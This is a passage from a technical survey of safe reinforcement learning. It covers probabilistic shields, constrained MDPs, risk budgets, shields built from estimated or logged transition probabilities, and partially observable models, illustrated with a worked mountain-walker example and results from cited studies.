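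Memory made a large difference for the greedy agent on the large drone model, where the memoryless shield allowed 16% of proposals and the offline shield allowed 74%. In the power model, the memoryless shield was often better. For example, at a threshold of 0.05, it allowed 99% of the random agent's actions, compared with 84% for the offline shield. A random agent keeps producing new histories, and a shield that relies on exact histories has to learn about each one separately.

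The risks for the online and optimistic shields are probably underestimated in some models, because they come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, while the other risks were calculated exactly with no time limit. In the power model, for example, the optimistic shield allowed all the greedy agent's actions and the simulated risk was about 0.165, but the agent's long-run risk without a shield is 0.479. The comparison also doesn't include how much reward the shielded agents earned. A shield that blocks a few crucial actions may reduce reward more than one that blocks many unimportant ones.

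All the shields were fast enough for many uses. On a single processor core, including simulation time, the classical shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 proposals per second, the offline shield 1,600 to 2,300, and the online shield 700 to 1,800. The online shield slows down as episodes get longer: on the small drone model, it handled 2,200 proposals per second with episodes of 10 steps but only 300 with episodes of 200. The classical shield needed at most about 11 MB of extra memory, whereas the shields built from logs needed up to 432 MB. Dropping the history reduced the offline shield's memory from 391 MB to 27 MB in the power model, but only from 229 MB to 194 MB on the small drone model.

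In most cases, the offline shields needed about 40,000 steps of data to come close to their final share of allowed actions.

### Blocking before or after the agent proposes

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or afterwards, by correcting its choice. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shielding. Preemptive shielding suits an agent that can handle a list of actions that changes from state to state, and the agent then never proposes an action that the shield has to correct. Post-posed shielding also works with a fixed policy that can't be retrained, because the agent needs no information about the shield.

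A post-posed shield needs a rule for replacing a blocked action. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. If none is safe, it picks a safe action that the agent did not list. Heck and colleagues keep the agent's probabilities for the value-preserving actions and scale them up to sum to 1. If the agent gave all of these actions probability 0, the shield chooses among them uniformly at random. For a probabilistic threshold, the substitute should be value-preserving, because any other substitute would itself add risk.

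If the agent is still learning, it needs a reward for each action the shield blocks. The designer can punish the blocked proposal or give it the reward that the substitute action earned. An agent given the substitute's reward never learns to avoid unsafe proposals, and a punished agent may still make some after training, so the shield must stay on in both cases. In a grid world with a moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues found that a learner that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best route, while learners that proposed a single action or received punishments settled on worse ones.

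Shielding does not have to slow learning. In the same experiments, a simulated car with a shield learned to drive round a block faster than one without, and it never hit a wall. In Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of its two rules without changing the learner's performance.

The usual proofs that a learning algorithm converges still apply if the shield and the environment together form an ordinary MDP. This requires that the rule for choosing substitutes stay fixed and that the learner can observe the shield's memory, such as its tally. An online shield does not meet the first condition while it is still adding proposals.

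### Checking whether a shield is too loose or too strict

To test whether a memoryless shield that blocks single actions is safe, we can delete the blocked actions from the MDP and compute the highest risk of any policy in the smaller model. If that risk is at most λ, the shield is safe for every agent. In the running example with λ = 0.2, an additive allowance of 0.06 passes, because it blocks returning and the highest remaining risk is exactly 0.2. An allowance of 0.1 fails, because the highest risk is then 1. Computing the highest risk requires handling end components first.

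If the shield fails the test, it may still be good enough for one particular agent. If that agent's policy is fixed, the shielded system is a Markov chain, and a model checker can compute the risk of reaching a bad state. The result no longer holds if the agent keeps learning.

A shield is probably too strict if it blocks many proposals while the agent's risk stays far below λ. In the corridor with λ = 0.1, the classical shield blocked 98% of the greedy agent's proposals and left all the permitted risk unused. A shield may also be too strict if the agent stops making progress. When that happens, Jansen and colleagues lower δ until the agent moves on, then restore it. But lowering δ lets more dangerous actions through, and the rule doesn't limit how much risk these add over a long run. Extending a shield from a log between episodes relaxes it while keeping the risk within λ.

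All these checks assume that the transition probabilities are correct. If the probabilities are estimates, the shield needs a margin for error. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, builds a shield with such a margin from logged data. A shield learned without a model needs different evidence of safety.

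## Maximising reward under a safety requirement

A shield leaves the agent to maximise reward. If the model and the rewards are known, a program can instead compute the policy directly, maximising reward either among the safest policies or among all policies whose risk is at most λ.

### The most reward among the safest policies

The first step is to delete every action with a positive safety loss, which leaves exactly the safest policies. Even these policies sometimes end in a bad state, though, and what an agent earns in those runs is usually of no interest. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues therefore maximise the long-run average reward per step over the runs that stay safe. To restrict the model to those runs, they drop the states where V* is 0 and change the probability of each remaining transition to

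P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) / V*(s)

For a value-preserving action, the average of V*(s′) is V*(s), so the new probabilities add up to 1. In the running example, climbing and descending remain, and their probabilities become:

- climb, stay at A: 0.5 × 0.855 / 0.855 = 0.5
- climb, reach B: 0.45 × 0.95 / 0.855 = 0.5
- descend, reach G: 0.95 × 1 / 0.95 = 1

Deleting the fall and scaling up 0.5 and 0.45 to sum to 1 would give the wrong probabilities, 0.526 and 0.474. A walker on the ridge is more likely to survive the rest of the trip than one still at A, so a larger share of the survivors reached the ridge on their first climb than this scaling gives.

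Multiplying the new probabilities along a history from s to t shows why the formula is right. The intermediate values of V* cancel, which leaves the original probability of the history times V*(t)/V*(s). An agent that takes only value-preserving actions stays safe from t with probability V*(t), so this product is the probability of the history given that the agent stays safe forever. The program can then maximise average reward in the new MDP with a standard method. The procedure takes polynomial time and needs two calls to an existing tool such as Storm. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues conjecture that it also works when the second objective is any other measurable function of the run.

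Only one policy is left in the running example, so there is nothing to choose. Suppose a second path led down from the ridge to a richer valley and was also safe with probability 0.95. The program would keep both paths and choose the one to the richer valley. If the second path were safe with probability 0.949, the program would delete it, no matter how rich the valley was.

### Reaching a goal quickly

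The same procedure can find the quickest policy among those most likely to reach a goal, with V* replaced by the maximum probability of reaching it. Here the deletion over-approximates the set of policies most likely to reach the goal, because it also keeps policies that never reach it, as in the earlier example of the open door.

The new probabilities make these useless policies easy to recognise. Under any policy that remains, the chance of arriving in the new model is the original chance divided by the best possible one. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when it arrives with probability 1 in the new model. If it might never arrive, its expected number of steps is infinite, so minimising the expected number of steps rules it out. Storm could minimise the expected cost of reaching a target only if the agent could reach it with certainty, which is often impossible for a robot on a frozen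 lake. The new model also gets round this restriction.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues tested this method in the Frozen Lake comparison described earlier, which concerns reaching a goal as well as safety. Each of the 100 layouts had 10 × 10 cells with walls round the border. Each inner cell became a wall with probability 0.1, and each cell still empty became a hole with probability 0.1. The robot was ten times as likely to move in the direction it chose as to slip to a given side.

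Storm's strategy maximises only the chance of arriving. On nine layouts in ten, it took at least twice as long as the quickest strategy with the same chance of arriving, and often far longer. The table shows five of the layouts, and its last two columns give the average number of steps in runs that arrive.

| Best chance of arriving | Shortest path | Quickest optimal strategy | Storm's strategy |
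|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 9 | 76 | 76 |
| 0.52 | 18 | 300 | 629 |
| 1.00 | 5 | 113 | 9,367 |
| 0.91 | 10 | 11 | 5,880 |
| 0.91 | 5 | 13 | 149,358 |

Storm solved the problem it was given. On the grid described in the first section, its strategy keeps the robot circling in an area at the left until the robot happens to slip out. Such a strategy is little use to a learning method that runs simulations of fixed length, because most of them end before the robot arrives.

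### The most reward within a risk limit

Suppose the walker accepts a risk of up to λ = 0.17 from A, above the minimum of 0.145, and would rather cross than climb. An MDP with a limit like this is called a constrained MDP, and a linear program can solve it.

Assume that every policy eventually ends the episode, either in a bad state or in a state like G where nothing is left to decide. Let y(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, and let r(s, a) be the reward for doing so. The program is:

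maximise Σ r(s, a) · y(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a

subject to

- Σ y(s, a), summed over the actions a in s, equals the expected number of times the agent enters s, plus 1 if s is the start
- Σ P(bad | s, a) · y(s, a), summed over all s and a, is at most λ
- y(s, a) ≥ 0

The first condition holds for every state s in which the episode continues. The expected number of entries into s is Σ P(s | s′, a′) · y(s′, a′). The second condition limits the risk, because an agent enters a bad state at most once and so the expected number of such entries equals their probability.

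The solution gives a policy in which the agent chooses action a in state s with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of y over all actions in s. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, use the same kind of program for several targets at once. They prove that if any policy reaches the targets with given probabilities, some memoryless randomised policy reaches each target with at least the same probability. The expected counts can be infinite if the agent may wander forever, so they first remove the states from which it cannot reach any target.

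The identity for the total safety loss gives a shorter form of the risk condition. A policy's risk is the minimal risk plus its expected total loss, so the walker may lose at most 0.17 − 0.145 = 0.025. With c for the expected number of crossings and t for the expected number of returns from the ridge, the condition is

0.055 · c + 0.095 · t ≤ 0.025

If crossing earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns anything, she should never return, and c can be as large as 0.025/0.055, or about 0.45.

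### Why the best policy may need a coin

No deterministic memoryless policy achieves this. "Climb, descend" has a risk of 0.145 but never crosses, while crossing at once has a risk of 0.2. The walker can instead choose between them at random at the start, crossing with probability 0.4545 and otherwise climbing and descending. Her risk is then 0.4545 × 0.2 + 0.5455 × 0.145 = 0.17.

She has to remember the draw. If she drew again each time a climb left her at A, her overall probability of crossing would be 0.625, and her risk would be about 0.179. To keep the overall probability at 0.45, a memoryless policy has to cross with a probability of only 5/17, or about 0.29, on each visit to A.

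Randomness in the environment can partly replace the coin. She could decide to cross only after two failed climbs in a row have left her at A. This happens with probability 0.25, and the strategy has a risk of 0.159. Crossing after one failed climb would raise the risk to 0.1725, which is more than is permitted. Without a coin, she has to leave some of the permitted risk unused.

In their 2026 paper on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show that an agent can maximise undiscounted total reward under a single risk limit by choosing at random, once at the start, between at most two deterministic policies. Under their assumptions, these policies need no memory if the safety requirement is only to avoid certain states.

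When rewards are discounted, a policy with memory can earn more than any memoryless one. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the reward for crossing by 0.9. A walker who draws once at the start crosses immediately or never, so her expected reward is still about 0.455. The best memoryless policy sometimes crosses only after several climbs, so its expected reward is lower, about 0.431. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011) prove in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* that an agent with several long-run average rewards may need both memory and randomness even to come close to the best combination of them.

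### Keeping the remaining risk in the state

A linear program needs a variable for every action in every state, and the rewards have to be known in advance. An agent that learns its rewards by trial and error needs another way to stay within the limit. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a risk budget to the state. Their construction has three steps:

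1. Compute an upper bound β(s) on the minimal risk of every state, such that in each state some action has an average β(s′) of at most β(s). In other words, 1 − β must be a certificate for a lower bound on safety.
2. Replace each state s by pairs (s, q), where the budget q is between β(s) and 1. The agent starts with q = λ.
3. At each step, let the agent choose a mixture of actions and a budget for every possible next state. Each new budget must be at least β there, and the average of the new budgets must be at most q.

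If β is the exact minimal risk, the walker with a budget of 0.17 at A can set her next budgets to 0.145 at A, 0.05 at B, 0 at G and 1 at X. The average next budget is 0.2 if she crosses and 0.145 if she climbs, so she may cross with probability 0.45. If she climbs and is still at A, her budget of 0.145 no longer allows any crossing, so she doesn't need to remember the draw.

She could also save the extra risk for later. If she climbs with certainty, she can set the budget at A to 0.195 and leave the one at B at 0.05, since 0.5 × 0.195 + 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.17. The spare 0.025 becomes 0.05 at A, because the climb leaves her there only half the time. When it does, she may then cross with probability 0.91.

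The proof of safety resembles the one for certificates. The expected budget never rises, and the budget in a bad state is 1, so the probability of having reached a bad state after any number of steps is at most λ. This holds for every memoryless policy in the enlarged model, including a poor one from early in training. The limit therefore applies throughout training, provided that the program knows the transition probabilities relevant to safety, even if it doesn't know the rewards. The limit applies to each episode separately, so failures can still add up over a long training run.

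The budgets do not reduce the achievable reward if β is the exact minimal risk, because the best policy in the enlarged model is also the best safe policy in the original. If β is only an upper bound, the reward approaches the best possible as β approaches the minimal risk, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below λ. Value iteration from above would give a β that is too low. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration instead.

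The enlarged model has infinitely many states and actions, which makes learning harder. However, the learner needs to consider only mixtures of at most two actions, because the budget imposes a single inequality. In the 2026 paper, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also simplify the choice of next budgets by adding the same margin to β in every possible next state, up to a budget of 1. If the walker climbs with a budget of 0.17, the margin is 0.026, so her next budget is 0.171 at A or 0.076 at B. This rule is cautious because it puts some of the spare risk where she may have no use for it. *ProSh* (2025) uses a budget of expected discounted cost for agents that have no model.

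### How the budgets worked in training

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their 2025 method in six environments:

| Environment | States relevant to safety | Risk limit | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 |
| Colour bomb, small | 81 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Colour bomb, large | 900 | 0.05 | 250 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 each | 0.01 | 600 |
| Pac-Man | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

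In media streaming, the agent has to keep a data buffer from running empty without using its fast setting more than 20 times. In the colour bomb and bridge environments, it has to reach a goal on a grid without hitting bombs or falling into lava. In Pac-Man, it collects coins and avoids one ghost.

The learner was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With the budgets, it stayed within the risk limit throughout training in every environment. On the four grids with goals, its reward reached or nearly reached the maximum of 1. It converged within 100,000 steps, usually slightly later than PPO without a shield. The difference was much larger in bridge crossing, where the unshielded learner went straight for the goal and the shielded one had to find a way round the lava.

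The researchers also ran two common methods without a shield. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward and adjusts the size of the penalty as it learns. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) restricts each policy update so the estimated cost stays within the limit. Both seemed to learn the safety constraint but earned much less reward than the shielded learner, possibly because they converge slowly when the limit is strict.

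To check this explanation, the researchers raised the limit to 0.5 and ran each method three times instead of the usual ten. With this limit, CPO found the best policy in the small colour bomb grid and in media streaming, though much more slowly than the shielded learner. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either environment. In the larger colour bomb grid and both bridge environments, neither method converged within a million steps. The comparison favours the shield in one respect, because it is given the transition probabilities relevant to safety, while the other two methods have to learn from experience.

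### A limit in every state

A risk limit at the start allows very reckless behaviour in unlikely situations. Suppose the walker with λ = 0.17 keeps climbing and always saves her spare risk for the case in which she is still at A. The spare risk doubles with each climb, so after five failed climbs her risk budget is 0.945 and she may do almost anything, even though she is still where she started. The overall risk remains 0.17 because the probability of five failed climbs in a row is only 1/32.

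The designer of a self-driving car may want the limit to hold from every state, but this is not always possible. With a limit of 0.1, for example, the walker can meet it from B but not from A. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2022) requires the most rewarding action that meets the limit in each state, or the least dangerous action if none meets it.

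Lee and colleagues also require a deterministic policy, because it is easier to explain. The obvious algorithm may then never converge. In their example, an agent at state 1 can try to go left, towards a bad state, or right, towards state 2. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the other with probability 0.3. From state 2, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to state 1. Each step reduces the reward by 1, which favours going left because that ends the episode sooner. The risk limit is 0.85.

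If the agent's policy is to go right, going left once and then returning to the policy has a risk of 0.82. That is within the limit, so the algorithm switches to going left. But an agent that always goes left repeats the dangerous move whenever it comes back to state 1, which raises the risk to 0.89, above the limit. The algorithm then switches back to going right, and it alternates between the two policies forever.

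To remedy this, they test each action over horizons of 1, 2, 3 and more steps, and permanently exclude it once it fails. The set of permitted actions can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing. On a grid beside a cliff, the ordinary algorithm kept switching for limits around 0.8 and often classified unsafe policies as safe, while the new one settled on policies within the limit. The new algorithm is more cautious, however, because an action stays excluded even if later changes elsewhere would make it acceptable. *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (2023), by the same researchers, defines an update and proves it stable, but this update gives even more cautious policies. The paper then relaxes it with a heuristic that also settles in the two-state example.

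### When the safest policy does too little

If the walker can wait on the ridge forever, descending has a loss of 0.05, so the first method deletes that action. Making arrival the second objective does not help, because waiting is the only action left on the ridge.

A risk limit above the minimum does help. With waiting allowed, the minimal risk from A is 0.1. The cheapest way to use additional risk is to climb first and then sometimes descend:

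| Risk limit λ | Probability of descending from the ridge | Probability of reaching the valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 0.145 | 1 | 0.855 |

Between 0.1 and 0.145, each additional 0.01 of risk raises her chance of arriving by 0.19. Above 0.145, more risk doesn't help, since no policy gives her more than a 0.855 chance of arriving. A designer who sees these figures would probably choose 0.145 or give up on the trip. Few would choose 0.12, where she stays on the ridge more than half the time she reaches it.

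In a larger model, the curve of best trade-offs has many straight pieces. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs in which the number of pieces grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states, even with only two targets. They also show how to approximate the curve to any chosen accuracy in time polynomial in the size of the model.

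## When the probabilities are estimated or the state is not seen exactly

The calculations so far assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities and that the agent always knows its state. In practice, designers usually estimate the probabilities from data, and a robot may have to infer its position from a camera image. Either kind of uncertainty lowers the level of safety that the designer can guarantee.

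### From counts to intervals

Suppose N walkers try the climb and k of them fall. The natural estimate of the probability of a fall is k/N. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2 · exp(−2Nε²). Setting this chance to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 18,400 trials. Halving the error takes four times as many.

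A guarantee for the whole model requires all the intervals to be correct. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* ensures this by dividing δ equally among the transitions. The running example has seven uncertain transitions: two for crossing, three for climbing and two for descending. With δ = 0.05, each transition gets 0.05/7, and the designer needs about 28,200 trials of each action. This number grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions, so a model with a million transitions needs about 87,500 trials per action. But every action in every state needs its own trials, so if each action has three possible results, the total is about 29 billion.

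Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound for rare events. If 1,000 walkers try an action and none falls, its upper limit on the risk of falling is still 0.043. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use in their 2026 paper, is based on the exact distribution of the number of falls and lowers the limit to 0.0037. This helps greatly in safety problems, where the fatal transitions are often the rare ones.

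### The worst-case safety value

The intervals turn the model into an interval MDP, like those that an earlier section built by dividing continuous systems into cells. Its worst-case safety value W is 0 in the bad states and 1 in the certainly safe states. Elsewhere it satisfies

W(s) = max over actions a of (min over permitted probabilities of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · W(s′))

As with cells, a program finds the minimum by giving the least safe states as much probability as the intervals allow. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, V* is at least W in every state.

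Suppose the designer knows each uncertain probability in the running example to within 0.01. In the worst case, descending from B has a safety value of 0.94. Climbing from A then leads to X with probability 0.06, to B with its minimum probability of 0.44, and back to A with the remaining 0.5. The walker eventually reaches B with probability 0.44/0.5 = 0.88, so W(A) = 0.88 × 0.94, or about 0.827. In the best case, W(A) is 0.883. An error of 0.01 in each probability can therefore change the safety value by about 0.028.

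The loop at A causes much of this. Suppose climbing leads to a bad state with probability 0.06 instead of 0.05, and to B with probability 0.01 less than before. If nothing else changes, V*(A) falls from 0.855 to 0.836. Each climb lowers her probability of staying safe by 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, and the loop makes her climb twice on average.

Loops that repeat more times on average magnify errors in the probabilities more. Suppose each climb left her at A with probability 0.99, took her to B with probability 0.009 and killed her with probability 0.001. V*(A) would still be 0.855, but she would climb 100 times on average. Moving 0.001 of probability from B to X would then lower the safety of climbing to 0.76, and crossing would be the better choice.

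### Why samples alone are not enough

The calculation of W(A) assumed that the valley is certainly safe. If the designer has to learn this from data too, the worst-case safety value is 0, however many steps are recorded without a rockfall. After 10,000 such steps in the valley, the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is still a risk of 0.00037 per step, and any positive risk there makes V* equal to 0 everywhere.

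*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that no learning algorithm can avoid this difficulty without further assumptions. In its example, an agent at a junction has two actions. The first leads to a safe state with probability p and the second leads to a bad state with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays at the junction. The agent doesn't know which action is which. The probability of avoiding the bad state is 1 if the agent always takes the first action and 0 if it always takes the second.

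Until the agent has seen someone leave the junction, it can only guess. To learn a nearly optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 samples for p = 0.001 and 2.3 million for p = 0.000001. Since the agent doesn't know p, no fixed number of samples is enough.

An objective written in linear temporal logic is learnable if an algorithm can come within any chosen ε of the best policy with any chosen confidence below 100%. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, the confidence and the size of the model, but not on the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that an objective is learnable exactly when, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any history determine whether it satisfies the objective. "Avoid the bad states for 100 steps" is therefore learnable, but "avoid them forever" is not,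 even with a simulator that can try any action in any state.

They also ran existing learning algorithms on the junction problem, with the safe state as the goal and p between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to find a good policy nine times out of ten.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for safety and traces it to an abrupt change in the best policy. For the climber on the ledge from an earlier section, staying is perfectly safe and jumping is fatal. Suppose each probability changes by one in a million, so that staying kills her with that probability per step and she survives a jump with the same probability. Staying forever now means certain death, so her best policy is to jump at once. That policy has a safety of 0 in the original model.

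Discounted rewards avoid this problem because a small error in the probabilities changes their value only slightly. But the paper proves, for a broad class of conversions, that a designer who doesn't know the probabilities cannot convert safety into a discounted reward and be sure that policies nearly optimal for the reward are also nearly optimal for safety.

One solution is to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 0.001, then 3,688 uneventful steps in the valley show with 97.5% confidence that no rocks fall there. But the designer cannot confirm this assumption from the data. If rocks fell with probability 0.0001 per step, the designer would still see 3,688 uneventful steps about 69% of the time and would wrongly conclude that the valley is perfectly safe.

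Knowing which transitions exist also helps, since the graph search can then find the states that are certainly safe. But this does not limit the number of samples needed, because two actions may both leave a state very rarely, one mostly to safe states and the other mostly to bad ones, and sampling cannot distinguish them until the first exit.

Yang and colleagues list other options, such as setting a time limit or accepting the best guarantee that the data support. The second still gives a correct lower bound on the probability of avoiding bad states, with the stated confidence, but the bound may be 0.

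### Robust shields

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use such a lower bound to build a shield. Their earlier design, described in the previous section, gives the agent a risk budget and requires that the average budget after each step be no larger than the current one. The new version requires this for every set of probabilities that the intervals permit. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows meets the risk limit during and after training.

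Such a shield exists only once the worst-case minimal risk is at most λ. In the running example, an error of 0.01 gives a worst-case minimal risk of 0.173 from A, so no such shield exists for a limit of 0.17, even though the true minimal risk is 0.145. The table shows roughly how much data the designer needs, assuming a known graph, Hoeffding intervals with 95% confidence for the whole model, and observed frequencies that equal the true probabilities.

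| Risk limit λ | Largest usable error | Trials of each action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0199 | 7,100 |
| 0.17 | 0.0090 | 34,900 |
| 0.15 | 0.0018 | 881,000 |

The confidence level matters as much as the risk limit. With 95% confidence, the intervals may be wrong for one dataset in twenty, and a shield built from such a dataset has no guarantee. A 95% level is therefore weak when the risk limit is 0.01. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% in the running example takes only about 2.1 times as many trials.

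Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the reward lost by using the shield shrinks as the intervals narrow, if some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires. For undiscounted rewards, their bound on this loss depends on how long an agent can act before its outcome is decided. Their general estimate of this time grows exponentially with the number of states, so the bound is of little use for large models.

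They tested the shield on two versions each of media streaming, colour bomb and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. For comparison, they built a second shield that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Learners using the second shield often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently broke the safety requirement. This is expected, because sampling errors make some actions look safer than they are, and a learner that uses its whole risk budget then exceeds the limit.

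The robust shields met the requirement throughout. They earned less reward when data were scarce, but came close to the reward of the shield with the true probabilities as the samples grew. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples were too small to build a robust shield.

Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. A policy with a 5% risk has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation, so the case for strict limits depends more on the proof than on these measurements. The method also needs a simulator where someone can try every action in every state, including the fatal ones.

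### Shields from old data

Sometimes the designer has no simulator, only a log of what an earlier policy did. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* builds an interval MDP from such a log, assuming that the designer knows the graph and which states are unsafe. The shield allows an action if its worst-case probability of reaching a target before any unsafe state is above 1 − θ. If every state has at least one action that passes this test, then with high confidence (90% in the paper's experiments) every allowed action also meets the threshold in the true model.

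The guarantee applies to each action separately and doesn't account for the risks the agent has already taken. Small risks can therefore add up however accurate the intervals are, as they can under the other limits on single actions described earlier.

The paper combines the shield with safe policy improvement, a family of methods for finding a policy that, with high probability, performs better than the old one. One of these methods, SPIBB, copies the old policy wherever the log contains too few examples of an action, which is safe only if the old policy was safe. The shielded version first removes the blocked actions from the old policy and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones, so that the copied policy also avoids blocked actions.

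The experiments covered Frozen Lake, a boat near a waterfall, randomly generated MDPs and a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states. The researchers repeated each one 1,000 times with fresh data and reported the average of the worst 10 runs as well as the overall average. Shielded methods did better than unshielded ones with small datasets, both on average and in the worst runs, and about equally well with large datasets. In Pac-Man, even the worst 10 shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, the shielded robot avoided the holes when data were scarce, but often failed to reach the goal.

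### Learning the model while acting

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* considers an agent that knows the graph and collects data as it learns, but has neither a log nor a simulator it can set to any state. Every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the intervals and builds a new shield, and the agent continues under it.

The designer has to choose whether the shield judges an action by the highest or the lowest risk in its interval. Suppose an action's risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A worst-case shield blocks the action, while an optimistic shield allows it. At the start, when nothing is known, an optimistic shield allows nearly every action. Under a worst-case shield, almost every action is over the limit, so the shield falls back on allowing those closest to the safest.

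Blocking an action also prevents the agent from learning about it. Suppose the records contain 1,000 crossings, 200 of them fatal, and only 20 climbs, of which 10 ended at A, 9 on the ridge and 1 in a fall. Assume that the descent is already well known. With Hoeffding intervals at 95% for each probability, the two choices look like this:

| Action at A | Worst-case safety | Best-case safety | True safety |
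|---|---|---|---|
| cross | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| climb | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.855 |

A walker who plans for the worst case crosses every time and never finds out that climbing is safer. An optimistic walker climbs, and the new data soon narrow the interval. But optimism is dangerous when the unfamiliar action is fatal, because walkers discover this only when one of them dies.

The paper reports this effect in a task where one aircraft must avoid another. The agent found an imperfect route early, and repeated use made that route look safer than less familiar ones. A worst-case shield then kept the agent on it. As a result, worst-case shields did not always lead to the safest final policies.

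To escape such traps, the agent in the experiments takes a random action in 5% of its steps, and the shield does not restrict these actions. This helped it find better routes in two of the five test environments, but no guarantee covers the random steps during training.

The researchers ran each configuration 100 times. In most environments, training with the adaptive shield produced about as many violations as training with a shield that had the true probabilities. The number of steps the shield looked ahead made a large difference in two environments, crossroads and gravity. In crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road whose danger comes later. In gravity, it collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The percentages are the chance that the final policy produces an unsafe episode.

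| Steps of lookahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The limit θ was 0.05 throughout, but in the aircraft task the final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes at every lookahead. Rebuilding the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy from 7.0% to 12.9% in that task. In gravity, it lowered the share from 8.2% to 0.0% but left the agent with a negative reward.

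### When the agent cannot see its state

An agent that knows every probability may still not know which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives an observation at each step, and several states can produce the same observation. Its policy can depend only on the observations and actions so far.

Suppose fog makes A and B look the same. The walker knows that she starts at A, but then sees only fog until she reaches the valley or falls. At each step she can either head for the valley, which means crossing from A or descending from B, or take the path, which means climbing from A or returning from B.

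If she heads for the valley at once, her safety is 0.8. If she takes the path once first, it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.8275. If she takes it twice first, it falls to about 0.774, because she may have walked back down from the ridge. Her best policy is to take the path once and then head for the valley, which requires memory because she sees the same fog both times. The safety of a memoryless policy is at most about 0.803, even if it chooses at random. In clear weather, she could achieve 0.855.

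The history matters because she can use it to estimate where she is. After surviving one step on the path, she is at A with probability 0.526 and at B with probability 0.474. This distribution is called a belief. We can treat beliefs as the states of a new, fully observed MDP, but there may be infinitely many beliefs, so the methods for finite models no longer apply directly.

### Certain safety with hidden states

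To avoid bad states with certainty, the agent only needs to know the set of states it might be in, not the exact probability of each. After each action, the new set contains every state that the action could have led to from the old set and that fits the latest observation. A program can build a graph of these sets, count any set that contains a bad state as bad, and run the search for certainly safe states on the graph. But a model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 50.

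Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) prove in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* that an agent may need this much memory. In their example, the agent enters one of several loops whose lengths are different prime numbers, and all positions in all loops look the same to it. The agent has one numbered action for each loop and one special action. A numbered action is fatal only at the last position of its own loop. The special action is fatal everywhere except at the last position of a loop, where it returns the agent to the start. Each numbered action that is not fatal has a one-half chance of returning the agent to the start, which the agent can recognise.

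The agent can stay safe by counting its steps. At each step, it picks a numbered action whose loop would not be at its last position. This works until the count reaches the product of the loop lengths, when every loop would be at its last position. Any numbered action might then be fatal, and only the special action is safe. If the lengths are the first ten primes, the loops have 129 positions in total, but the product is about 6.5 billion. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that an agent with fewer memory states than the product is certain to fail eventually, even if it chooses its actions at random.

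An agent that could count only to 1,000 would eventually fail, but not until it stayed in the loops for about 1,000 steps in a row. The average wait for such a run is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. As with other results about unlimited time, a realistic deadline makes the problem much easier in this example.

Hidden states also make the basic questions harder to answer:

| Question about a starting state | State visible | State hidden |
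|---|---|---|
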